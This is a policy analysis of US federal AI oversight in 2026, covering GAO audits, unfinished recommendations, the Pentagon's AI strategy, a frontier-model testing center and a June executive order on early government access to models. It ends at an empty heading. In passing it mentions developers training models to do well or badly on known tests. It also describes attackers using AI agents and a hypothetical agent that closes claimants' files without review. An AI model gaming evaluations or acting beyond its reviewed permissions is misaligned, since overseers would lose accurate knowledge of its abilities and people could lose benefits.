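On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy under the name Department of War (2026), a secondary title the department adopted in September 2025. One section, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism," is presented as a clarification of "Responsible AI." Under it, the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." The department had 180 days to include standard language permitting "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

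The 2020 principles concern how the department develops, tests and controls a system, while the 2026 passage mostly concerns the model a vendor supplies and the terms that come with it. A model could give politically neutral answers, come with no contractual limits and still misidentify targets. The two ideas overlap a little, because truthfulness is part of reliability.

Hegseth did not withdraw the ethical principles, and GAO still described Responsible AI in October 2026 as the way the department implements them. But the strategy never mentions them, and it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new directives. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the strategy also keeps the department's stated preference for meaningful human control without explaining how that fits with "any lawful use." Commanders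 could interpret the combination in different ways.

The strategy is much clearer about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The department must be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists problems with authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The department's ethical principles, tenets and implementation plan all come from internal documents, so the board could in principle waive parts of them.

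A serious argument for this is that a military that fields a useful system two years late may lose people in the meantime, and a review limited to the risks of going ahead leaves out those losses. But an unreliable system can also get people killed, so the argument supports faster testing more than less testing.

### Would trustworthy AI spread faster?

The department also promotes Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption. According to the 2022 plan, people hesitate to use AI they don't trust, so making it trustworthy will help it spread. CDAO still says on its website that "technology is useless without trust." The Responsible AI Division's task was to speed up adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove unnecessary policy barriers.

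If senior leaders were acting on this theory, we would expect them to staff the division as part of the push for speed. Hegseth's strategy orders the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities to bring technical staff into AI roles faster. A month later, seven of the division's ten positions were empty and officials didn't expect to fill them. The strategy also requires monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects deploy and measures of how much people use AI systems, but CDAO had no comparable measures for Responsible AI.

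Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, defended the reorganization in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), arguing that the move under research and engineering had let the office "move much more quickly" and focus on delivering AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led CDAO's predecessor, thought it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority." The January strategy suggests that AI in general is still a priority. But Mapes was describing faster delivery, and oversight work could stall even as delivery speeds up.

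CDAO has had wider staffing trouble. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news outlet, reported that several senior leaders had left and quoted one unnamed official who called the organization "clearly in crisis." Another official told DefenseScoop that eliminating the chief technology officer's directorate had minimal effect because CDAO's other directorates had strong technical staff of their own. The vacancies in the Responsible AI Division may be partly due to general turmoil, and not only to a choice about priorities.

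The theory might also be wrong. In December 2025, with much of the Responsible AI plan unfinished, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all three million of its personnel access to commercial AI models. Missing safeguards evidently didn't prevent a wide rollout. But access to a chatbot is a weak test of trust, because an officer who drafts memos with one might still refuse to rely on AI to identify a target.

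CDAO could start to test the theory with the usage data it already has to collect. It would need to record which systems had gone through a Responsible AI assessment, then compare how often operators use and override assessed and unassessed systems. The comparison would be imperfect, since components might assess their best-run projects first.

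## Why do the gaps persist after auditors report them?

Agencies face no set penalty for leaving an audit recommendation undone for years, and many lack the staff, guidance or contract terms to carry it out. GAO made 35 recommendations about federal AI in December 2023, and agencies had carried out four by July 2025. Auditors have established why a few specific failures happened, but most of the broader explanations come from officials describing their own difficulties.

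### Do the rules change too fast?

In July 2025, 94 federal AI requirements applied across the government or affected all of it, according to GAO's catalog. They come from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. Ten groups in the executive branch oversee or advise on AI.

The total number of requirements overstates the burden on any one agency. Fifteen of them apply to OMB itself, and those for the National Science Foundation include a scholarship program and a network of research institutes.

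Frequent changes to the rules are a more plausible explanation. OMB replaced its first memorandum on buying AI after just over six months. In July 2024, GAO began checking how three agencies were meeting the privacy requirements in President Biden's executive order. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, and GAO switched to reviewing OMB's new memoranda.

An agency that expects new rules has a reason to put off work that those rules might undo, as the IRS did when it suspended some of its AI governance in 2025. But GAO's catalog only describes the requirements and doesn't test whether having so many, or changing them so often, makes agencies less likely to comply. Changes to the rules also can't explain why agencies broke ones that stayed in place. Agencies have had to keep an AI inventory since 2020, and USDA's rule on security approvals was a decade old when inspectors found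 that most of the department's AI didn't comply with it.

### What officials say gets in the way

For a July 2025 review, GAO asked officials at 12 agencies what made generative AI hard to use and manage.

| Difficulty | Agencies out of 12 | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with existing federal policy | 10 | Slow adoption more than missing safeguards |
| Getting technical resources, such as computing power | 8 | Limited testing |
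| Funding | 7 | Limited testing and monitoring |
| Hiring and training skilled staff | 6 | Weak assessments and reviews |
| Keeping rules on acceptable use up to date | 6 | Late or outdated policies |

The last column is an interpretation, because GAO did not ask officials why safeguards were missing. It also did not check whether the agencies with the most difficulties had the worst compliance. The most common complaint was that existing rules, such as those on privacy and cybersecurity, could hinder the adoption of generative AI.

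Agencies started projects despite these difficulties. The 11 of the 12 agencies that had to report their AI uses listed a total of 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. More than half of the 282 were still being planned or developed, so the increase reflects ambition more than AI in service. But if money and experts are scarce and the number of projects keeps growing, each project is likely to have less money and fewer experts for its safeguards.

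Audits of individual agencies support the complaint about staff shortages. The team that keeps the IRS's AI inventory lost most of its people in early 2025, and the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. GAO has recommended that the IRS identify the AI skills it needs and plan how to fill the gaps.

Two inspectors general found that a shortage can also reflect an agency's priorities. TIGTA found that managers in the IRS's research unit had not prioritized documenting their data checks, and USDA's inspectors found that the department had put deployment ahead of controls. Because these findings about cause come from auditors, they are stronger evidence than officials' accounts, but each covers only one agency.

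### Guidance that leaves out the details

OMB tells agencies to protect privacy when they use AI but gives them little help with it. Over three days in January 2025, 12 experts convened by GAO identified ten privacy risks, such as AI identifying people in anonymized data, and 13 challenges in managing such risks. GAO set aside three challenges that OMB could not reasonably address, such as gaps in privacy law, and compared the other ten challenges with five OMB documents.

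OMB had fully addressed two of the ten and partly addressed eight. It had also told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI by December 2025 without specifying which privacy risks to consider. M-25-21 acknowledges that its list of risk factors does not cover privacy.

For example, agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it, but the experts said it can be hard to evaluate a model without using sensitive data. OMB's guidance doesn't explain how to keep that data from being exposed during the test, so each agency has to work out its own method.

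GAO found that the guidance is incomplete, but it did not examine agencies' privacy practices in this review, so it did not establish that the incomplete guidance caused any agency to fall short. An earlier GAO survey offers some support for that link. In 2022, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said they had trouble applying privacy requirements to new technologies, and 13 of the 20 blamed a lack of federal guidance or their own lack of expertise.

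Better guidance would not be enough, either, because an agency can still lack experts even with complete guidance on hiring them. GAO rated OMB's guidance on the skills shortage as complete because it urges agencies to recruit and train people, and added that this should help "if effectively implemented."

GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and provide more information on the eight challenges OMB had only partly addressed. OMB did not comment. GAO pointed out that existing councils of chief AI officers and privacy officials could share the information, so OMB might not have to issue another memorandum.

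### AI that arrives through a contract

Agencies sometimes acquire AI they did not set out to buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, VA and the General Services Administration (GSA). In one, GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment. The vendor included a customer service chatbot, although GSA had no requirement for one.

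Buyers who don't expect AI have little reason to put AI terms in the contract. GAO warned that this could leave agencies facing unexpected costs and unprepared for models becoming less reliable.

Agencies can also lose useful contract terms when they buy AI quickly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one. Officials told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Homeland Security has since retired the tool. GAO does not say whether the tool was high-impact, but an agency with a similar contract for high-impact AI would have to do all the continued testing itself.

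Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department all described the same six areas of difficulty:

- finding technical experts
- protecting government data and intellectual property rights
- buying quickly enough to keep up with AI
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing before and after the award
- predicting costs

These are again officials' accounts, and GAO cautions that its 13 purchases do not represent all federal AI contracts.

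GAO did establish the cause of one narrower failure. None of the four buying agencies was systematically recording what it learned from AI purchases. Officials said this was because their policies did not require it, and GAO read the policies and found no such requirement.

The missing records make it harder for staff to learn from earlier AI projects. VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts after deciding that the improvement did not justify the extra cost. VA was buying other AI for suicide prevention, but staff did not document any lessons from the failed project. FEMA staff noticed that a tool for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but did not record the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

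Agencies can correct problems with early contracts in later ones. Officials at Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery, said that early contracts lacked the clear requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable, so they were adding performance requirements to later ones. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

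### What happened to the 35 recommendations?

GAO's 2023 recommendations are the best available test of whether agencies fix problems after an audit, because they cover 19 agencies and GAO has tracked each one.

| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the agency's AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Finish a plan to bring AI into line with the 2020 executive order or retire it | 10 | 0 |
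| Plan for the agency's role in regulating other people's AI | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide guidance, communication and staffing | 6 | 3 |

The four recommendations that agencies carried out concerned an OMB roadmap, two documents on job rotation programs, and the Transportation Department's plan for regulating AI. None required an agency to correct its AI inventory or deal with AI that broke the rules.

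As of July 2025, GAO counted four recommendations as closed. In April 2026, its tracking page listed the same four as closed, but its status notes on individual recommendations dated from January to August 2024. "Open" can therefore mean that the agency has done nothing, that it has acted but not proved it to GAO, or that GAO has not updated the entry. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, said in June 2024 that it had corrected its inventory, but it did not give GAO a copy to check.

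GAO's more recent letter *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), sent to Homeland Security in July, lists all three of the department's AI recommendations as open. *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), sent to the Office of Personnel Management in January, does not list that agency's two unfinished AI recommendations. But the letter covers only matters for the chief information officer, so their absence does not show that GAO closed them.

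Agencies had carried out four of GAO's 35 AI recommendations by July 2025. That is a poor result, but the recommendations were only 19 months old. Across the government, agencies have carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, but that rate is not directly comparable because agencies had more time to act.

#### Closed: Transportation's plan

GAO asked the Transportation Department to review its legal authority over AI applications and send OMB a plan for following a 2020 memorandum on regulating AI. The department agreed and submitted the plan in April 2024. GAO checked the documents and closed the recommendation.

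The department could carry out this recommendation by producing a document. GAO's other recommendation, that the department correct its AI inventory, stayed open because the inventory the department submitted followed the previous year's instructions.

#### Open: VA's inventory

VA agreed to correct its inventory and sent GAO its 2023 version the following June, but GAO found that required information was still missing. The recommendation was still open in January 2026, according to GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to VA's acting chief information officer.

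The letter helps explain why VA might not have hurried. It lists 38 open recommendations for that official, on subjects from patient records to software licenses. GAO gave four of them priority status, but not the one on the AI inventory. VA has also had to fill in a different form each year, although each new form was another chance to give complete answers.

Homeland Security's record suggests that narrow recommendations are easier to finish. In less than a year, the department's cybersecurity agency carried out all eight recommendations from GAO's review of its tool for detecting personal information. After 19 months, the department had finished none of its three recommendations from the 2023 review. Most of the eight concerned one tool with a known owner, while the three required work across a very large department.

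#### Disputed: the White House science office

GAO asked the Office of Science and Technology Policy to tell agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI. The office refused. It argued that the relevant executive order requires it to help decide which agencies have this duty but does not require it to tell them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.

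GAO has the better argument about what would make the order work, though the office may be right about what the order literally requires. Some agencies told the auditors they did not know they were on the list, and an agency is unlikely to carry out a duty it doesn't know it has.

### How a new order can close an old recommendation

A change of policy can make a recommendation lapse, as happened with one of the four completed recommendations. In 2020, President Trump ordered OMB to publish a roadmap for its guidance on federal AI use. OMB had not done so by the time GAO drafted its 2023 review. President Biden then issued an executive order listing actions and deadlines for OMB. OMB argued that the order replaced the roadmap, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented in July 2024.

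President Trump rescinded Biden's order six months later, which also ended the schedule GAO had accepted. In April 2026, GAO's tracking page still listed the recommendation as implemented. This may matter little in practice, since OMB's 2025 memorandum sets its own deadlines. But a reader who saw only the status would think the government still had that schedule.

Other agencies had based their promised corrections on rules that were later rescinded. The Education Department was writing guidance to satisfy both the 2020 order and Biden's. The Treasury Department pointed to a plan it would publish under M-24-10, which OMB rescinded in 2025. The 2020 order is still in force, so GAO's reasons for these recommendations still apply, but the agencies may have had to redo some of the work.

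GAO can also close a recommendation as "no longer valid," so a falling number of open recommendations is weak evidence that agencies are solving the problems. GAO closed eight of its highest-priority recommendations to OMB this way between August 2024 and August 2026, according to its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The letter does not link any of the eight to AI or give reasons for closing them.

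### Who can make an agency comply?

OMB has the most direct authority because it writes the rules and can ask agencies for proof of compliance. None of the audits describes OMB ordering an agency to switch off an AI system that lacked safeguards, though it might have done so privately.

OMB has also been slow to meet its own obligations. According to GAO, as of May 2024 it had not given agencies the template for AI plans that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required. It declined to meet the auditors who compiled the 2025 catalog. It has carried out 50% of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, and it had 176 open recommendations in June 2026. GAO's August 2026 letter to OMB's director highlights fraud, improper payments and the government's list of its programs, but not AI.

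Congress can write a recommendation into law, hold hearings or withhold money. It made the AI inventory a legal requirement in 2022, and a House subcommittee heard testimony about VA's AI in September 2025. GAO's recommendation on VA's inventory was still open four months after the hearing. There is no public sign that Congress has withheld money from an agency for failing to follow the AI rules.

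Even the legal requirement to publish an AI inventory has had limited effect. The Small Business Administration did not publish one until March 2026, two months before GAO reported the omission. The audit may have encouraged the agency to act, but OMB's deadline for the 2025 inventories had also just passed.

Courts have limited grounds for enforcing the minimum practices for managing AI risk. Executive orders usually state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court, and OMB's memoranda are instructions from one part of the executive branch to others. Someone wrongly denied a benefit could challenge the decision under other laws, but the judge would likely consider whether the denial was lawful and might never need to ask whether the agency had finished an AI impact assessment. The audits do not report any court order that enforced the minimum practices.

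The remaining rule is that agencies must stop using AI that doesn't comply. A version of this rule dates from the 2020 executive order, which told agencies to make their AI consistent with its principles or retire it. GAO found in 2023 that ten agencies had no finished plan for doing this, and all ten of the resulting recommendations were still open when it last reported on them.

Agencies have sometimes enforced the rule on their own AI uses. VA pulled back four high-impact uses around the April 2026 deadline, and the Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. But the IRS was still using high-impact AI without finished impact assessments that September. The rule depends on agencies deciding to give up tools their own staff want to use.

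### Too little enforcement, too much paperwork or the wrong target?

The case for stronger enforcement rests mainly on the inventories. Fifteen went uncorrected for at least a year and a half, even though most agencies did not object to GAO's recommendations and filling in a missing project stage takes little money or technical skill. The experts GAO consulted on privacy thought federal law lacks ways to hold agencies accountable for how they buy and use AI, and organizations have too few incentives to protect privacy.

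But stronger penalties could backfire, because they would give officials even more reason to decide that a use was not high-impact.

The White House has blamed bureaucracy for agencies' slow adoption of AI, and many officials agree that existing policy gets in the way. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. There is also some evidence that simpler rules help with compliance. Agencies left fewer questions blank after OMB shortened the inventory form in 2025. VA was an exception, dropping many answers it had given the year before.

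Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, combines parts of both arguments. The combination of AI and procurement rules is hard to follow, and M-25-21 leaves each agency to build its own process for managing risk. Well-funded agencies may be able to do this, but small ones may lack the staff. Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules, so the problem predates the current memorandum.

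Limited capacity probably helps explain why the gaps persist, but it is not the only reason. Langevin uses Homeland Security as an example of a department with relatively strong AI governance, yet the department had completed none of the three recommendations it received in 2023. Langevin also argues that the new memorandum loosened the rules for waivers, but this is less convincing because OMB kept the two earlier grounds for granting them and agencies have reported hardly any.

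A third possibility is that the rules and audits focus too much on documents. GAO closed its recommendation to the Department of Transportation after receiving a plan, and USDA's inspector general will close most of its recommendations after seeing copies of a checklist, a template and similar papers. GAO found that OMB offers no specific measures of how well agencies protect privacy when they use AI. An agency could meet many of these requirements without learning how often its AI makes mistakes.

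An AI tool's performance is harder to check than its paperwork. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that there are no well-defined universal tests for AI because AI services vary so much. Agencies don't always need one. TIGTA found serious faults in an IRS chatbot by typing in 53 search terms. But auditors still need records to learn what a tool is for and how staff have tested it, as GAO found when Homeland Security could not produce the data behind its detection tool.

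Weak enforcement seems to best explain why agencies haven't corrected their inventories. Staff shortages and poor contract terms probably matter more for testing and monitoring, which take skill and access to the system. Nobody has collected the evidence needed to separate these explanations properly, but some of it would be fairly easy to get.

Congress could make part of an agency's AI budget depend on finished impact assessments. If weak enforcement is the main problem, the agency would probably complete more of them. But it might instead relabel its high-impact uses to avoid the requirement, and those uses would still go unassessed.

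To test the complaint about paperwork, OMB could have a few agencies record the hours they spend on each assessment, then give half of them a shorter process. If paperwork is causing the missing safeguards, the agencies with the shorter process should use the time they save to do more testing. If they only deploy AI sooner, the paperwork was slowing adoption but did not cause the missing safeguards.

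An inspector general could test whether the required documents protect people by choosing high-impact AI uses at random and measuring how often each one makes mistakes that staff fail to catch. If uses with complete files made such mistakes at least as often as similar uses without them, the documents would be doing little to protect people.

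## What do the gaps imply for government oversight of more capable AI?

The gaps are a reason to worry about how the government would oversee the most capable AI, but they don't show that it would fail. Auditors have measured how well agencies govern the AI they use themselves. Overseeing the companies that build the most capable systems, often called frontier models, is a different task, done mostly by different people under different rules. Officials have to find out what a new model can do, judge whether it is too dangerous to release, and delay the release if it is.

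### The argument from one task to the other

Someone who thinks the audits bode badly for the oversight of developers could argue as follows:

1. To oversee AI, a government has to know what systems exist, classify their risks correctly, test them independently, employ skilled staff and be able to stop a system.
2. Auditors have found weaknesses in all five where agencies govern their own AI.
3. Whatever causes those weaknesses would also affect the government's oversight of developers.
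4. The government would therefore probably oversee developers badly.

The list of needs is hard to dispute. The evidence of weakness is more limited than it sounds, because much of it is missing documents rather than failed tests. The argument depends most on the claim about causes, which is better supported for some of the five needs than for others.

| What oversight needs | A weakness auditors found in agencies | What differs for developers |
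|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what exists | The IRS left contractors' AI out of its inventory | Few companies build frontier models, but outsiders can't see unreleased ones |
| Correct risk classification | USDA had no record of reviewing eight uses that looked high-impact | The government, not the company, decides which models are covered |
| Independent testing | Agencies often couldn't show how well their AI worked | A specialist center tests models |
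| Skilled staff | The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten posts | The center is also small, but its job is narrower |
| Power to stop a system | The IRS kept using high-impact AI without finished assessments | The government has already forced two models off the market |

The comparison holds best for self-reporting, because an agency's inventory depends on what its staff report, and officials may first hear of an unreleased model from its developer. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

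An AI developer would probably omit a model for a different reason, though. IRS officials didn't list ID.me's AI because they didn't know about it. A developer is very unlikely to forget its best model, so failing to report it would probably be deliberate. Clearer instructions could fix much of the IRS's problem but would do little to make an unwilling company report.

### The center that tests models

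The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

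A missing impact assessment at VA is poor evidence about whether CAISI's specialists can measure how much a model would help someone attack a computer network. That work is quite different from filling in an inventory. CAISI also has a much narrower job than a chief AI officer, who may have to keep track of hundreds of uses across a department.

The center's funding is a weaker advantage. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That is still far more than civilian agencies typically sought for their AI officers' work in 2025. But testing a frontier model is harder than compiling an inventory, and the center has to compete for experts with the companies whose models it tests.

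The center's mission is also mixed. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses the center, listed five focus areas for it. Two were spreading AI through the US economy and encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad. A third, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, comes closest to checking it for danger. Agencies' chief AI officers have a similar conflict.

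Outsiders used to be able to judge some of the center's work. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the center's expertise and its public research, which compared leading Chinese models with American ones and reported significant security vulnerabilities. That month, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center had still not resumed publishing in November, ABC News reported, although members of Congress had started asking why in August.

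Some related work has continued in public. In July, NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data should make it harder for developers to train their models on the test. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). But publishing a test does not replace publishing a particular model's results.

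The center's leadership has been unstable, as at several agencies that auditors criticized. In April 2026, its director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

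Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. Both predictions are hard to check. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the public would be unlikely to notice while the center publishes no reports.

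Neither GAO nor the Commerce Department's inspector general appears to have published a review of the center, which would be the most direct evidence of whether agencies' weaknesses extend to oversight of more capable AI. An auditor could choose several recent models and check when the center received access, what it tested, whether it found dangers the developer had missed, and what officials did with the results.

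### Early access to new models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave intelligence and security agencies the leading role in classifying frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a process with several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and for other advanced cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
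2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing. The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

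The government classifies models instead of letting developers label their own, which removes one of the main problems with agency inventories. But the order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that is unremarkable at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could catch such a model through its separate agreements with developers, but those are also voluntary.

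The NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. The order requires the director to consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but they all work for the same administration.

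#### How voluntary is it?

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary." In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. The models became available again on July 1, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

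On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it did so at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies have seen what can happen to one that doesn't cooperate. Conner also wrote this article, so the two are not independent assessments. The center is an advocacy group that strongly opposes the administration on many issues.

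The argument about pressure on companies is persuasive. OpenAI complied two weeks after the government acted against its rival, and its chief executive called the limited launch "bad news." But all of this happened before the administration finished the framework in August, so it is better evidence of how officials behaved without settled rules than of how the framework works.

It also complicates the comparison with agencies. M-25-21 orders agencies to stop using AI that lacks the required safeguards, but nobody reliably enforces this. With developers, officials disclaimed any licensing power and then took two models off the market within days. The government can evidently stop a frontier model, at least for a while, but it has no published rule for when to do so. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules." The audits provide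 little evidence about this danger, because agencies have hardly ever been too quick to switch off their own AI.

#### What is public?

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The executive order is public, but the administration had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

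Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for details of the government's AI evaluation framework, Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In October, it was still unclear to outsiders which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments, Conner reported. In November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

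There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and details of what the models can do might help attackers. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't know who makes each decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it.

Secrecy also limits auditing, because only someone with access to the framework can check whether the government is following it. OMB publishes its rules for agencies' own AI, so anyone can check an agency's AI inventory against them, as reporters did in April 2026.

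### AI agents inside agencies

More capable AI is also changing the task that auditors have examined. An AI agent is a system that carries out complex tasks with considerable autonomy and makes decisions as conditions change. Federal agencies have begun to adopt agents. For example, the IRS listed one for checking the code that sets up its cloud systems, and a part of the Pentagon told GAO that it was using agentic AI.

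OMB's inventory is a poor way to track AI agents. Suppose a benefits department gives its staff an AI office assistant from a large vendor.

1. In January, the department reports that it uses commercial AI to draft and summarize documents. OMB lets it report these uses collectively, so there is no entry describing what the assistant does for each team.
2. In March, the vendor updates the assistant so that it can open case files, send messages and change records. The department hasn't bought anything new, so nobody in procurement reviews the change.
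3. In May, one team tells the assistant to write to claimants whose files lack a document, then close the file of anyone who doesn't reply. To the team, this is still the tool it has used all year.
4. The next inventory is due the following January. The team's new use will appear individually only if someone realizes that it is no longer just drafting.

The new use is probably high-impact because closing a file can cut off access to a benefit. M-25-21's definition covers "decisions or actions," so it would apply to an agent that closes files itself. The department should have had the seven minimum practices in place before the team started. The definition works reasonably well here, but for eight months no routine step prompts anyone to apply it.

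A capable agency might still notice the change. Agencies should reassess an assistant already labeled high-impact after a major update, because they have to monitor such AI. The problem is greatest for tools that agencies first judged harmless. Langevin also points out that the memorandum leaves the frequency and depth of reassessment largely to each agency.

Each of the steps is plausible. One vendor gave the General Services Administration (GSA) a chatbot it hadn't asked for, and USDA admitted that vendors were adding generative AI faster than it could review it. According to Langevin, GSA launched USAi.gov in August 2025 as a platform for spreading general-purpose AI throughout the government. Many agencies could use a single tool on such a platform for very different purposes.

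Agents are also hard to describe in an inventory entry. A department can describe a model that scores applications by naming its input data and the score it produces, but an agent may take different steps each time. A useful entry would state which systems the agent can change, which actions need a person's approval, and whether the agency keeps a log of what the agent did. But in 2025 OMB dropped its question about whether AI could act without direct human involvement.

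GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reported that attackers had begun using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one case from June, attackers had agents find new techniques in security research and test them against different security products. Defenders have trouble using AI security tools because the tools are hard to test and there is too little data and guidance on how to use them. GAO suggested expanding AI testing environments and developing ways to govern AI so that defenders can adopt it safely.

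The assessment concerns cyberattacks and defense, so it provides only limited evidence about agents that process claims or edit records. But the difficulty of testing matters for agencies too. The June executive order directs Homeland Security to help civilian agencies get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Agencies that have struggled to list and assess much simpler AI may therefore receive some of the models that the government tests for danger.

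### Which remedies would fix which failures?

Four possible remedies address different failures that auditors have documented. Each also has a version that would apply to developers.

| Remedy | Audited failure it addresses | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous inventory | The IRS took 31 months to list a tool that flags insider threats | AI that nobody reports |
| Independent evaluation | The cybersecurity agency couldn't produce the data behind its detection tool | Whether anyone acts on the results |
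| Outcome reporting | The IRS didn't routinely compare its models' suggestions with examination results | Errors that nobody detects |
| Dedicated staff | The Pentagon's Responsible AI council stopped meeting for months | Managers who put deployment first |

#### Continuous inventories

The IRS already had something close to a continuous inventory of its AI uses, and staff still added dozens of them late. Reporting AI agents more frequently won't help much if employees don't recognize what they should report.

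An inventory would work better if it drew on records that agencies already create, such as purchases, software accounts and system permissions. In the benefits example, the department could require a review whenever an AI tool was given permission to change records. That would catch the problem in March, before any claimant lost a file. An inventory built this way would still miss a free chatbot on an employee's own phone.

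For developers, the equivalent would be notice while a model is still in development. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Independent checks matter more for developers than for agencies because a company has more to gain from an incomplete report.

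#### Independent evaluation

Agencies need help with testing as well as pressure to do it. GAO found that OMB's guidance did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. An outside evaluator could supply the missing expertise, and sharing one team among several agencies would cost less than having a team in each.

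For frontier models, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and relevant staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so a company could see why it did or didn't qualify.

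This would be better than having the NSA check its own judgment, but the assessors would not be fully independent, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might be reluctant to tell an important customer that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. An extra assessment would also have to fit within the 30 days of early access, or start sooner. Publishing a short unclassified summary of each assessment would help outsiders notice if the assessors never disagreed with the NSA.

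#### Outcome reporting

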